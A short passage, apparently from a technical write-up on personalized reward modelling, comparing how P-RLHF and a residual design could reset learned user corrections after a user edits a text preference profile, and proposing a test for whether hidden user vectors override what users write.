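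P-RLHF could provide a similar switch by replacing the user's ID vector with the generic one after an edit, since its training already covers text paired with the generic vector. The residual design allows a more selective reset, because the edit shows which weights the user wants to change. The system could clear the correction on those weights and fit it again using only later choices. Ben's weight on detail would then start at 0.3, as he asked, and the system would keep its learned correction for directness.

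Developers can check whether the hidden vector overrides the text profile by making the same edit to the profiles of users with short and long histories. After the system refits its vectors as usual, they can measure how much the edit changed the score gaps between responses. If the edit has less effect for users with longer histories, the hidden vector is cancelling what users write.
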